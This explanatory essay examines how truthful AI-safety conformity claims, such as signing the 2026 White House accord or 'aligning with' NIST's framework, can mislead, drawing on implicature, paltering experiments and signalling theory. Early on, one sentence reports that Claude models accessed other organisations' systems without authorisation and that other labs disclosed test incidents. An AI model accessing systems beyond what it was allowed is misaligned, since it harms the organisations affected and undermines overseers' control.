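# When two truthful conformity claims mean different things about AI safety

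## What is a company claiming when it says it follows an AI safety framework?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often make public conformity claims about safety. A conformity claim is a statement that an organisation, process or product meets, follows or is aligned with a named set of requirements. In AI safety, the requirements mostly come from voluntary frameworks, which are standards, codes, pledges and company policies that no law obliges a company to adopt. Customers, investors and governments rely on these claims because few of them can inspect a company's models or records themselves. The White House accord of September 2026 is a convenient first example because six companies made the same promises on the same day.

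### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page agreement on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day. The executives were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed an order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so the accord's name refers to AI in general, not to a future machine beyond human ability.

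The fullest account of the text is in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what the models can do, and how well they are aligned, during training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
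2. An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the people doing all of this, receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

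The clause on hacking followed recent disclosures by AI companies. Mascellino recounts that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed test incidents of their own. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month, cited in the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), about 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

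The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories said it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, and they agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

The September text had no dates. The companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force in early December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed them:

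| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and "aim to hold" a meeting at which an independent board committee reviews compliance |

As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the dates is also a little odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably want to look at.

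Two hypothetical signatories, Alder and Birch, each hire an auditor. Alder hires a team of specialist evaluators in November, gives them three months with its unreleased models, training logs and incident records, and lets them publish what they find. Birch signs a contract with a consultancy on 30 December. In the spring, two consultants will read Birch's policy documents and send the board a private memo. On New Year's Day, both companies announce that they have hired an independent external auditor, as they promised in the White House accord. Both announcements are true, because the commitment, as reported, sets no minimum for the auditor's access, the length of the job or what the public gets to see.

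The phrase "operating as intended" is even looser, because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. If Birch sets up a monitor to read one conversation in ten thousand, and it does, then that control is operating as intended. If Alder intends its control to catch every dangerous request and it misses a few, then it is literally not operating as intended, even though it catches far more than Birch's.

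The six rivals behind the accord disagree about how large the risks are and could hardly have settled a detailed testing protocol at one White House meeting. According to the Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Zuckerberg said the purpose was to give people "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend", and presented the agreement as a start that the whole industry could accept. Loose wording may have been necessary to get everyone to sign, but a listener may learn little about Alder or Birch from a true statement that both can make. Working out how much a listener can learn from any conformity claim requires examining the claim's parts.

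### The parts of a claim

To understand the claim "We comply with the White House accord", a listener has to find out who is making it, what it covers, which requirement it refers to, how strong a commitment "comply" implies, what evidence there is for it, and who checked it.

Who makes the claim matters because the same words can appear in a press release, a statement signed by a chief executive or an outside auditor's report, and the consequences for the person who turns out to be wrong are very different in each case. The legal entity matters too. According to press accounts, Musk attended the signing for xAI, but the December commitments list SpaceX. A careful reader would want to know whose models and board the promise binds.

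Scope is the range of models, activities, sites and dates that a claim covers. The accord applies to training and deployment, but AI companies run some models that only their own engineers use, and Alder and Birch could reasonably differ on whether such a model counts as deployed. If Birch leaves those models out and then writes "we comply", most readers will assume the claim covers the whole company.

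The criterion is the requirement used to judge conformity. The accord contains two different kinds. "Hire an external auditor" is easy to check, because a company either has a contract or doesn't, but having one is weak evidence of safety. "Robust internal controls" is much closer to what people care about, but there is no agreed measure of robustness. A company that reports meeting the first kind of criterion can easily give the impression that it has also met the second.

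The strength of the claim also depends on its verb. "Complies with" and "meets" ordinarily mean that the company satisfies every requirement. "Follows" is looser, and "is aligned with" or "draws on" can be true of a company that has adopted only the parts it chose. The verbs inside the framework matter too. In international standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Press accounts of the accord differ on this point: in webindia123 the companies "must" put robust processes in place, while in Mascellino's article they "should" establish the four layers. A company that skips a step breaks its commitment if the word is "must", but not if it is "should". The December dates include an even softer verb. A company that only has to "aim to hold" a board meeting by 31 January can fail to hold it and still keep the commitment.

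Evidence can be a policy document, records of staff carrying out the policy, or test results showing whether the policy worked. Alder could produce all of these. On the day of its announcement, Birch has a signed contract and some policies.

### Who checked, and what they concluded

The last part of the claim has an established vocabulary. The international standard ISO/IEC 17000 defines the terms of conformity assessment, which means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. "Specified" only means that somebody has stated the requirement. It may come from a statute, a technical standard, a contract or the company's own handbook, and it may be strict or weak. The vocabulary describes the checking and doesn't address whether the requirement was worth setting.

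In a first-party assessment, a company assesses itself or its own product. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has an interest in using the product, as when a hospital group tests Birch's model before buying it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product.

By these definitions, three of the accord's four layers are first-party: the internal controls, the internal team and the board committee. The board committee is first-party even if its members are independent of management, because directors belong to the company whose conduct is in question. Only the external auditor could be a third party, and whether it is one depends on how independent it is from the company that hires it.

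ISO/IEC 17000 also defines an attestation as a statement, following a decision, that someone has demonstrated fulfilment of the requirements. It is called a declaration when the company itself issues it and a certification when a third party does, while second-party attestation has no special name. Accreditation is a third party's attestation that a certifier or other assessor is competent and impartial. The subheading of *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion piece on what it calls a giant loophole in the accord, is "Who audits the AI auditors?" The standards world usually answers that question with accreditation. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance services, so it has a commercial stake in that answer, but the question is still fair because the reported text of the accord has no accreditation requirement.

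Before issuing an attestation, the assessor chooses what to examine and how, carries out the tests or audits, reviews the results, and then makes a decision. If the attestation has to stay valid over time, the assessor returns to check again, which is called surveillance. The December deadline is for hiring auditors, which happens before any of these steps.

An auditor who assesses a company's controls may give assurance (a reasoned conclusion about a claim, with a stated level of confidence), refuse to give it, or report a list of faults. The company can truthfully say "an independent auditor assessed our controls" in all three cases. A quick reader could easily confuse this with a different claim, "an independent auditor concluded that our controls work."

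### Four kinds of framework

What "we follow it" can mean also depends on the sort of document that "it" is.

Some frameworks are guidance. NIST, the US government's standards institute, released its AI Risk Management Framework for voluntary use in January 2023. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. NIST intended organisations to use the framework "in varying degrees and capacities", and on the day of release it published statements from some that had already committed to "use or promote" it. On those terms, a company probably follows the framework unless it ignores it altogether.

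A certifiable standard contains requirements that an outside body can audit. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. A company can fail an audit against this standard, but passing certifies only its management system, not the safety of any particular model.

Pledges and codes are promises that several companies make together. Examples include the White House accord and the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more detailed, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Even in this code, a single measure leaves companies some choice. Under one measure, signatories give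 a member of the management body the job of supporting and monitoring risk management. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared this measure with what companies had in place. Anthropic had a single officer with defined duties, OpenAI had an internal advisory group that reviews reports and makes recommendations to the leadership, and Google DeepMind had a council that periodically reviews implementation.

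Finally, a company can follow its own policy. In AI the main example is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and a developer piloted the first one that September. By March 2025 there were twelve, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Developers may revise these policies as they learn more about the risks, so a claim to follow one needs a date or version number. These claims are also starting to matter legally. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve of the frameworks against 65 criteria, notes that new legislation increasingly includes them in reporting requirements.

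In practice the kinds overlap. The Seoul commitments were largely a promise by each company to write its own policy, so a company that keeps the pledge is following a criterion it drafted. Similarly, under the accord, each signatory is to have "minimum internal standards" for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. Because these standards are internal, Alder and Birch will each write their own.

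## How can two companies both tell the truth and mean different things?

When Birch announces that it has hired an independent external auditor, many readers will picture something close to Alder's arrangement, in which specialists spend months working with the models and records. Readers infer this even though Birch never claimed it. The inference is reasonable, because people constantly fill in what speakers leave unsaid and are usually right.

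### What the words mean and what listeners infer

The philosopher H. P. Grice was the first to study this habit systematically. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers, "I have to work." She has literally told him only about her job, but Alan will conclude that she isn't coming, and she means him to. Grice called this kind of unspoken message an implicature. Blome-Tillmann's *Conversational Implicatures (and How to Spot Them)* explains that the listener infers it from the fact that someone said those words in that context, not from their conventional meaning alone.

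Grice's explanation was that listeners expect speakers to cooperate, which includes giving enough information and staying relevant. Barb's job is relevant to Alan's question only if it keeps her from the party. Readers expect the same of a company's safety page. If a company writes that it aligns its work with a government framework, they assume the framework noticeably changed how the company builds its models, since otherwise there would be little reason to mention it. They probably also assume the company would have said so if the alignment covered only one product.

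A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. Barb could have said, "I have to work, but I'll come by afterwards." Similarly, a company could add that its claim excludes the models its own engineers use, and readers would stop assuming that those models were included. If the company doesn't add this, readers will keep that assumption, and the claim will still be true even if the assumption is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "misleading without lying" among the purposes that implicature serves.

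Paltering means actively using true statements to create a false impression. It differs from lying by omission, where the deceiver stays silent and lets someone keep a mistaken belief. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) measured how well paltering works.

In their main experiment, 80 students each played a landowner and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial development. The students earned a bigger bonus for a higher price, so they badly wanted to know the buyer's plans. They knew that the buyer's firm built housing, but not that it planned to build commercially this time, and the researchers prompted them to ask. Some buyers told the truth, some lied, and some paltered, beginning with "We have only ever developed residential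 property before."

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who then believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| A true but misleading statement | 8% | $46.5 million |
| A lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The small differences between the last two rows were not statistically significant. Before the sellers learned of the buyers' real plans, they also trusted the paltering buyers about as much as the honest ones. Afterwards, they evidently gave little credit for literal truth, since their trust fell by 1.9 points on a seven-point scale if the buyer had paltered and by 2.2 points if the buyer had lied.

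People who mislead others with true statements give themselves credit for telling the truth. In an online experiment, Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people to imagine selling a car that had twice failed to start. When the choice was between honesty and a lie, 55% chose to lie. When the choice was between honesty and paltering (misleading with a true statement, here about how well the car had started last week), 71% chose to palter, even though the researchers had set a lower chance of a sale for paltering (60%) than for lying (80%).

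Other researchers later accused Francesca Gino, one of the paper's five authors, of falsifying data in separate work, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a record of who collected the data for this paper, three of her four co-authors report that she had no part in collecting it for either experiment, and the fourth doesn't know. But they report that she was involved in a survey of 184 executives, so its finding that 52% admitted to paltering in at least some of their negotiations deserves more caution.

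The buyers in the experiment were negotiating and had instructions to mislead, whereas someone who writes "aligned with" on a company's safety page may sincerely believe it and not know how readers will interpret it. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular company is paltering. But readers can form the same false belief either way, and conformity claims create many opportunities for this.

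### The verb

The clearest examples involve NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, because companies describe their relationship to it in so many ways.

In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Microsoft writes of its development and release process that "we align this work with" the four functions of the NIST AI RMF. Elsewhere, it describes its case studies as "grounded in" the framework. Kontent.ai, a much smaller company that sells content-management software, promises "compliance" in a heading on its *NIST AI RMF* web page. Below that, it writes that it "makes an extra effort to follow these recommendations". In a statement to NIST, Workday, which sells human resources and finance software, called the framework "a concrete benchmark" for its approach to AI governance.

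These companies build very different things, so we can't tell from their wording which is more careful, but the wording does show how little the verbs specify. Govern, map, measure and manage are broad headings, and almost any company that thinks about risk does something that fits under each. "An extra effort to follow" is even looser, because an effort can be small and can also fail. A benchmark usually has a pass mark, and this framework doesn't have one.

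The looseness comes largely from NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* itself. NIST publishes a companion Playbook of suggested actions and tells organisations they may borrow "as many – or as few" as apply to their use case or interests. The framework's page also describes profiles, which are versions that users tailor to their own requirements, risk tolerance and resources. A company with a high risk tolerance and a small budget can therefore write a legitimate profile that requires rather little of it.

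Nobody at NIST checks a company's claim to be "aligned with the NIST AI framework". The framework has no formal certification, according to *NIST AI RMF 101* by the consultancy CompliancePoint. NIST says it does not offer certifications or endorsements for its older Cybersecurity Framework either. By contrast, accredited laboratories test encryption modules against a federal standard, and NIST validates those that pass and publishes a list of them with links to their certificates. A buyer can look up a vendor's claim about an encryption module in a few minutes. For a claim about the AI framework, the buyer has only the company's word and whatever else the company chooses to publish.

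Microsoft publishes more than the one sentence. Its report describes a central review before release, new methods for anticipating threats from AI agents, and consultations with more than 250 clinicians about a health product. Readers have to infer what Microsoft means by "align" from details like these, because a company that had done far less could truthfully use the same word.

### Which models the claim covers

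In 2023, companies signed an earlier set of voluntary commitments at the White House, and which models the commitments covered depended on when a company signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes both versions. It also scores the signatories and finds large differences between them.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed commitments in July that covered generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The listed examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, joined in September. By then the White House had changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own "current most advanced model".

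Suppose that someone could score the overall power of a model, and that the best one released anywhere scores 100. That model is Alder's. Birch's best scores 60. The two companies are about to release three new models between them:

| New model | Covered by the July wording? | Covered by the September wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's new flagship, scoring 110 | Yes | Yes |
| Alder's cheaper model, scoring 90 | No | No |
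| Birch's new flagship, scoring 80 | No | Yes |

The first commitment was to red-team models, which means having people attack them to find weaknesses. Under the July wording, Birch could sign and keep releasing models that were behind the frontier without having to red-team any of them. This may be why the White House changed the text for the September group, since companies like Adobe and Salesforce were not competing to build the most powerful model. Neither version covers Alder's cheaper model, although it is stronger than anything Birch makes and could easily have more users than Alder's flagship.

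The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the commitments cover every later model more powerful than GPT-4 and its contemporaries. If it refers to the time of each new release, they cover only models more powerful than any already released. A company could reasonably adopt either reading, and the difference between them grows every year.

Sometimes a promise covers almost nothing because of the company's line of business. The signatories also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, from theft. Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories largely don't develop models. Such a company can keep this promise with little effort, and its announcement will read just like that of a company guarding weights worth billions of dollars.

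### Which parts the company adopted

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Companies have since taken three different positions on it.

Most of the large developers signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) now lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Three weeks after publication, Elon Musk's xAI announced that it would sign only the chapter on safety and security, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and the Commission still lists it for that chapter alone. Meta refused to sign and remains absent from the list in late 2026. In Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's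 AI Code of Practice* (2025), its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objects that the code creates legal uncertainties for developers and contains measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

The AI Act binds all three groups, whether or not they signed the code. Signing only changes how a company shows that it complies. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other adequate means and report its measures to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission expects it to explain why those measures are enough, for instance by comparing them with the code's. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

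Anthropic can truthfully say that it signed the code. xAI can truthfully say that it signed the code's safety chapter, which is the same safety commitment Anthropic made. On transparency and copyright, xAI has to prove compliance some other way. If xAI told customers only that it had "signed up to the EU code", many would assume that it had accepted all three chapters. Meta's refusal to sign shows that it rejected this route to compliance, but doesn't show that its safety practice is weaker. Meta could truthfully say "we comply with the AI Act" if its own measures satisfy the law.

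Even a full signature can mean different things. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. Other companies may sign it too, and are then supposed to specify which of their models it will cover, but the list of signatories has no column for this. A developer of frontier models and a company with one modest language model can therefore look the same on the list, and both can put "signatory of the EU Code of Practice" on their websites.

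### Which version, and when

Rogers and colleagues open their paper with Bill Clinton's answer to a television interviewer in January 1998: "There is not a sexual relationship." The relationship with Monica Lewinsky had ended months earlier, so the present tense made the sentence true. Conformity claims also mostly use the present tense. "We follow the framework" doesn't tell a customer whether the company followed it last spring, when it trained the model the customer is about to buy.

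The opposite problem arises when a company announces something before it has done the work. The European Commission accepts that signatories may need time to put the whole code into practice, and gives the cybersecurity measures as an example. It won't necessarily treat a company as having broken its commitments if some of them are missing just after it signs. That seems fair to a company that signed within weeks of publication. But a company can sign months before it does everything in the code, and readers will often assume that a signatory already does.

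Frameworks also change. NIST is revising version 1.0 of its AI framework, so a claim of alignment without a version number will soon be ambiguous. The Commission plans to review its code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign each updated text. A company that signed in 2025 and declines the next version can still say that it signed the code. Signatories may also withdraw at any time, and their press releases about signing will probably stay online.

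The 2023 White House commitments have an even vaguer end date. The companies intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force, and the AI Act now covers some of those issues in Europe. It is unclear whether the commitments therefore lapse in Europe, everywhere, or only on the topics the Act covers. Two signatories could answer this differently and both still say that they honour their commitments.

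### Words that leave the decision to the company

In one of the 2023 commitments, companies promised to "work with industry peers and standards-setting bodies as appropriate" towards a technical system that would help people recognise AI-generated audio and images. Each company decides what is appropriate. One might send engineers to a standards group every month, while another might decide that a yearly call is appropriate for its size, which would be hard to disprove. A company can also work "towards" a system for years without producing one.

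Other phrases in the commitments are just as flexible. Companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, which could mean giving the team a veto over releases or a bigger budget for conferences. Wang and colleagues found no criteria in the commitments for whether a company had done enough, so they had to break the text into 30 yes-or-no questions before they could score anyone. Their scorers still sometimes disagreed, even with the same documents and no stake in the answer, and the researchers wrote more specific rules as they went along. A company judging its own conduct has a reason to read the criteria in its favor, and it has even more room to do so if it also wrote them.

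Flexible wording is useful because a bank's fraud detector and a general-purpose chatbot need different tests. Requiring identical steps for both would waste effort on one and miss dangers in the other. Companies are also still working out which safety measures are effective, and Wang and colleagues count the freedom to try different approaches among the advantages of voluntary commitments. But the need for flexibility doesn't justify keeping those choices private. A company that decides outside testing is unnecessary for its fraud detector can say so and explain why.

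### One claim from Alder and Birch

Suppose Alder and Birch now publish the same sentence: "We develop our models in alignment with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, with independent testing where appropriate." A fact-checker with full access to both companies would find it true of both.

| Source of difference | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| The verb: "in alignment with" | Staff compared the company's practice with each outcome in the framework and fixed the gaps they found | Staff read the framework and arranged the company's existing policies under its four headings |
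| Scope: "our models" | Every model, including those that only its own engineers use | The two models that it sells to the public |
| Part adopted | Detailed work under all four functions | Mostly "govern": written policies and a list of who is responsible for what, with a few suggestions from the other three functions |
| Version and date | Version 1.0, last reviewed in November 2026 | Version 1.0, reviewed once in 2023, before it designed its current models |
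| Discretion: "where appropriate" | Outside specialists test each major model before release | Outside testing happens when a customer's contract requires it, which has occurred once |

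## When does a true claim tell the listener nothing?

A customer who reads the same sentence on Alder's and Birch's websites will probably think a little better of both companies. Whether that is justified depends on how many companies with weak practice could also have published that sentence.

### The likelihood-ratio test

Suppose that before reading anything, the customer thinks 30% of AI companies have strong safety practice and 70% have weak practice. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives her new belief in one line:

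**odds of strong practice after the claim = odds before the claim × likelihood ratio**

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 30% chance is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a company with strong practice would make the claim, divided by the probability that a company with weak practice would make it.

Suppose there are 100 companies, of which 30 are strong and 70 are weak. Assume also that every company that can truthfully make the claim does so, which is realistic if the claim is free and flattering.

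| Strong companies that make the claim | Weak companies that make the claim | Likelihood ratio | Who makes the claim | Chance that a company making it is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 30 strong, 70 weak | 30% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27 strong, 42 weak | 39% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 27 strong, 7 weak | 79% |
| 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 9 strong, 42 weak | 18% |

The first row shows pooling, where strong and weak companies make the same claim, so the customer cannot use it to tell them apart. All 100 companies are telling the truth, but the customer still thinks each has a 30% chance of being strong. The claim in the third row is useful because few weak companies can make it, while it is just as common among strong companies as in the second row.

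In the last row, the claim is a reason to trust the company less. This could happen if careful companies refuse to use loose phrases such as "aligned with", while companies with little else to show use them eagerly. Field studies have found that worse firms displayed some seals more often than better firms did.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) gives these cases formal names. A signal is neutral if it leaves every possible prior belief unchanged, so an optimist who was 80% confident before a neutral claim is still 80% confident after it. This happens exactly when the signal is equally likely whatever the truth is. A signal is good news if it becomes more likely as quality rises, and bad news if it becomes less likely.

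A customer can learn more from a company's silence than from its claim. In the second row, 3 strong companies and 28 weak ones don't make the claim, so a silent company has less than a 10% chance of being strong. Hearing the claim raises the customer's estimate that a company is strong by nine points, while not hearing it lowers that estimate by twenty. In the first row every company makes the claim, so she can't learn anything from silence either.

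The ratio also depends on which companies she is comparing. If all six signatories of the White House accord meet their 31 December deadline, the claim "we have hired an external auditor" will have a ratio of one among those six. The claim may still help her distinguish them from developers that never signed.

Many safety pages list several frameworks. Ratios multiply, so even ten claims with a ratio of one leave the customer's estimate unchanged. Two claims with a ratio of 1.5 would raise it from 30% to 49%, but only if making the first claim doesn't make the second easier for a weak company. Often it does, because the same policies can support a claim of alignment with several frameworks.

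The percentages in the table are invented, and in practice the second column is the hard one to fill in. A reasonable start is to ask how little a company could have done and still made the claim truthfully. If the answer is "very little", most weak companies can probably make the claim.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists have studied why strong and weak speakers end up giving the same message. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't. The speaker sends a message, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both.

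Economists call communication cheap talk if the speaker loses no more by sending one message than another. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling equilibrium". In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing their behaviour while everybody else keeps to theirs. In a babbling equilibrium, the speaker's message doesn't depend on the facts and the listener ignores it. If the speaker wants the same response whatever the facts are, this can be the only equilibrium.

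A company that only wants to win a contract is in roughly this position. If customers rewarded companies for publishing the sentence about alignment, Birch would publish it as Alder does. Sensible customers would then stop rewarding it.

Requiring companies to be truthful helps the listener only if some of them couldn't truthfully make the claim. Wolitzky distinguishes cheap talk from verifiable information by whether the messages available to the speaker depend on the facts. A company that scored 40 on a test can't truthfully report 80. But if a claim is vague enough to be true of every company, they can all make it honestly, and it is still cheap talk.

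Sometimes the speaker and listener want similar things. Birch would like a hospital to buy its model, but not to trust it enough to let it set drug doses unsupervised. Crawford and Sobel showed that in such cases the speaker reveals only which band the truth falls into. The bands can be narrower, and the messages more informative, when their interests are closer.

In an example adapted from Wolitzky, companies' safety practice scores 0, 25, 50 or 75, and each company wants customers to rate it 18.75 points higher than it deserves. If customers believed exact reports, a company scoring 0 would report 25, because 25 is closer than 0 to the 18.75 it wants. Customers would therefore have to stop believing exact reports.

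If the four scores are equally common, a less precise arrangement can last. Companies scoring 0 admit it, and all the others send the same favourable message, which customers take to mean 50, the average of those companies' scores. Companies scoring 0 have no reason to send the favourable message, because the rating they want is above 0 but closer to 0 than to 50. But customers can't tell a company scoring 75 from one scoring 25.

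Cheap talk can also be informative when a company compares its own products. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and doesn't mind which one the buyer chooses. The seller can credibly say which is better, and under the example's assumptions this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, if an AI company earns the same from two models, customers could believe it about which has better safeguards. That would help a customer choose between the company's models, but not between the company and its rivals.

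In the laboratory experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, speakers conveyed less when their interests diverged from the listener's, as Sobel and Crawford expected. But they were somewhat more honest than this theory predicts, and their messages were consistently more informative. Some companies probably also hold back from saying things they could get away with. However, a marketing team and a lawyer have usually reviewed a press release, so it would be risky to assume that companies are as candid as experimental volunteers.

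### Signals that cost something

If a claim is too easy to make, a strong company can do something expensive instead. But this works only if the expense would be greater for a weaker company. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed why with the example of education. Employers can't directly see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see a degree. According to Kurlat and Scheuer, who extend this model, its central assumption is that education is purely wasteful but more costly for less productive workers. More productive workers can therefore use a degree to show that they are productive, even if they learn nothing useful.

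What matters is the difference in cost between strong and weak companies, not the size of the bill. Suppose that a reputation for strong safety practice is worth $10 million to either Alder or Birch:

| Action | Cost to Alder | Cost to Birch | Who does it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a statement of alignment | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Both |
| Give $8 million to safety research | $8 million | $8 million | Both |
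| Let outside testers publish everything they find | $2 million | $20 million | Only Alder |

The donation is by far Alder's largest expense, and it might do some good, but it doesn't help a customer tell the two companies apart. Letting testers publish their findings does help, because testers would find problems at Birch that Birch would have to fix or explain to its customers.

This difference in cost can disappear. If the testers always use the same questions, a consultancy could sell Birch a cheap way to prepare for them. Once Birch can pass for less than $10 million, it will take the test too, and customers will have to look for another signal.

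### Why silence should expose weak companies

Another line of theory suggests that strong companies shouldn't need expensive signals, since they can publish the facts. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this theory to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and the other by Milgrom, in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. The resulting argument is called unravelling.

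Suppose an outside laboratory has given five companies safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Customers know the five scores, but not which company has which. Each company may publish its score or stay silent.

1. If every company stays silent, customers assume that each has the average score, 60. The companies with 80 and 100 do better by publishing.
2. Customers now know that the silent companies have 20, 40 and 60, so they assume an average of 40. The company with 60 publishes.
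3. The remaining two average 30, so the company with 40 publishes.
4. Only the company with 20 is still silent, and customers know exactly what its score is.

Milgrom's argument also covers vague statements. In his model, a salesman may be as precise or as vague about the product as he likes, as long as what he says is true. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavourable. If a company announces a score of "at least 40", its customers assume that the score is 40, so a company that scored 80 has good reason to give the exact number.

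For conformity claims, this means assuming that a company did the least that would make its sentence true. Customers who read Alder and Birch's shared sentence this way would assume that both companies behave like Birch. Alder would then quickly publish the details that set it apart, such as its testing of internal models, and customers would infer from Birch's silence on those points that it had done less.

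### Why weak companies often stay hidden

Alder and Birch can go on publishing the same sentence because the conditions for unravelling rarely hold.

Milgrom's buyer has to be able to tell when the salesman is withholding something. A missing test score is easy to notice. A reader of a safety page would need to know that a company can tailor NIST's framework to its own appetite for risk, and that "our models" may leave out models that only its engineers use. Most readers don't know to look for these details, so they don't notice when they are missing. They also have no agreed scale of safety practice on which to look up the worst case.

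A second condition is that somebody can verify what a company publishes. Milgrom suggests that a product demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law could keep a salesman honest. But nobody can easily demonstrate that a company's managers would delay a profitable launch over a safety problem, so a claim that they would is cheap talk even if it is sincere.

Some companies also have innocent reasons for silence. Alder might keep the details of its biosecurity monitor secret so that attackers can't work around it. Others may not know how they would score. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when some sellers are uninformed, sellers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for uninformed ones.

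If the example with five scores also included five companies that had never taken the test and would average 60 on it, the companies with 60, 80 and 100 would still publish. The two with 20 and 40 would stay silent alongside the five untested ones, and those seven would average about 51. Even customers who reason perfectly couldn't avoid overrating the two weak companies. This also gives a company that expects a bad result a reason not to take the test.

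Finally, unravelling needs suspicious listeners. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where senders chose whether to disclose private information and receivers had to respond. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of what they hadn't been told. The senders seem to have understood this, since how much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were right on average.

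Modest trust is enough to stop the unravelling. If customers assume that a silent company scored 45 instead of 20, the companies that scored 20 and 40 both do better by staying silent.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion when receivers didn't get repeated feedback. Buyers of AI systems usually get little such feedback. A customer may use a model for years without learning whether the company left something important off its safety page, and serious failures that reveal such omissions are rare. Professional buyers who compare dozens of vendors may learn faster.

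### What a certifier chooses to reveal

If customers can't interpret silence and companies can't prove their claims, an independent certifier could inspect the companies and publish what it finds. But the certifier may profit from withholding some of its findings. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a certifier that can inspect quality and choose how much to disclose. In the class of markets Lizzeri analyses, a certifier with no competitors profits most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

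Suppose five companies sell services that customers would value at $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100 million if they knew how safe each one was. Customers assume that any company without a certificate is the least safe, so they offer it $20 million. The certifier charges every company the same fee.

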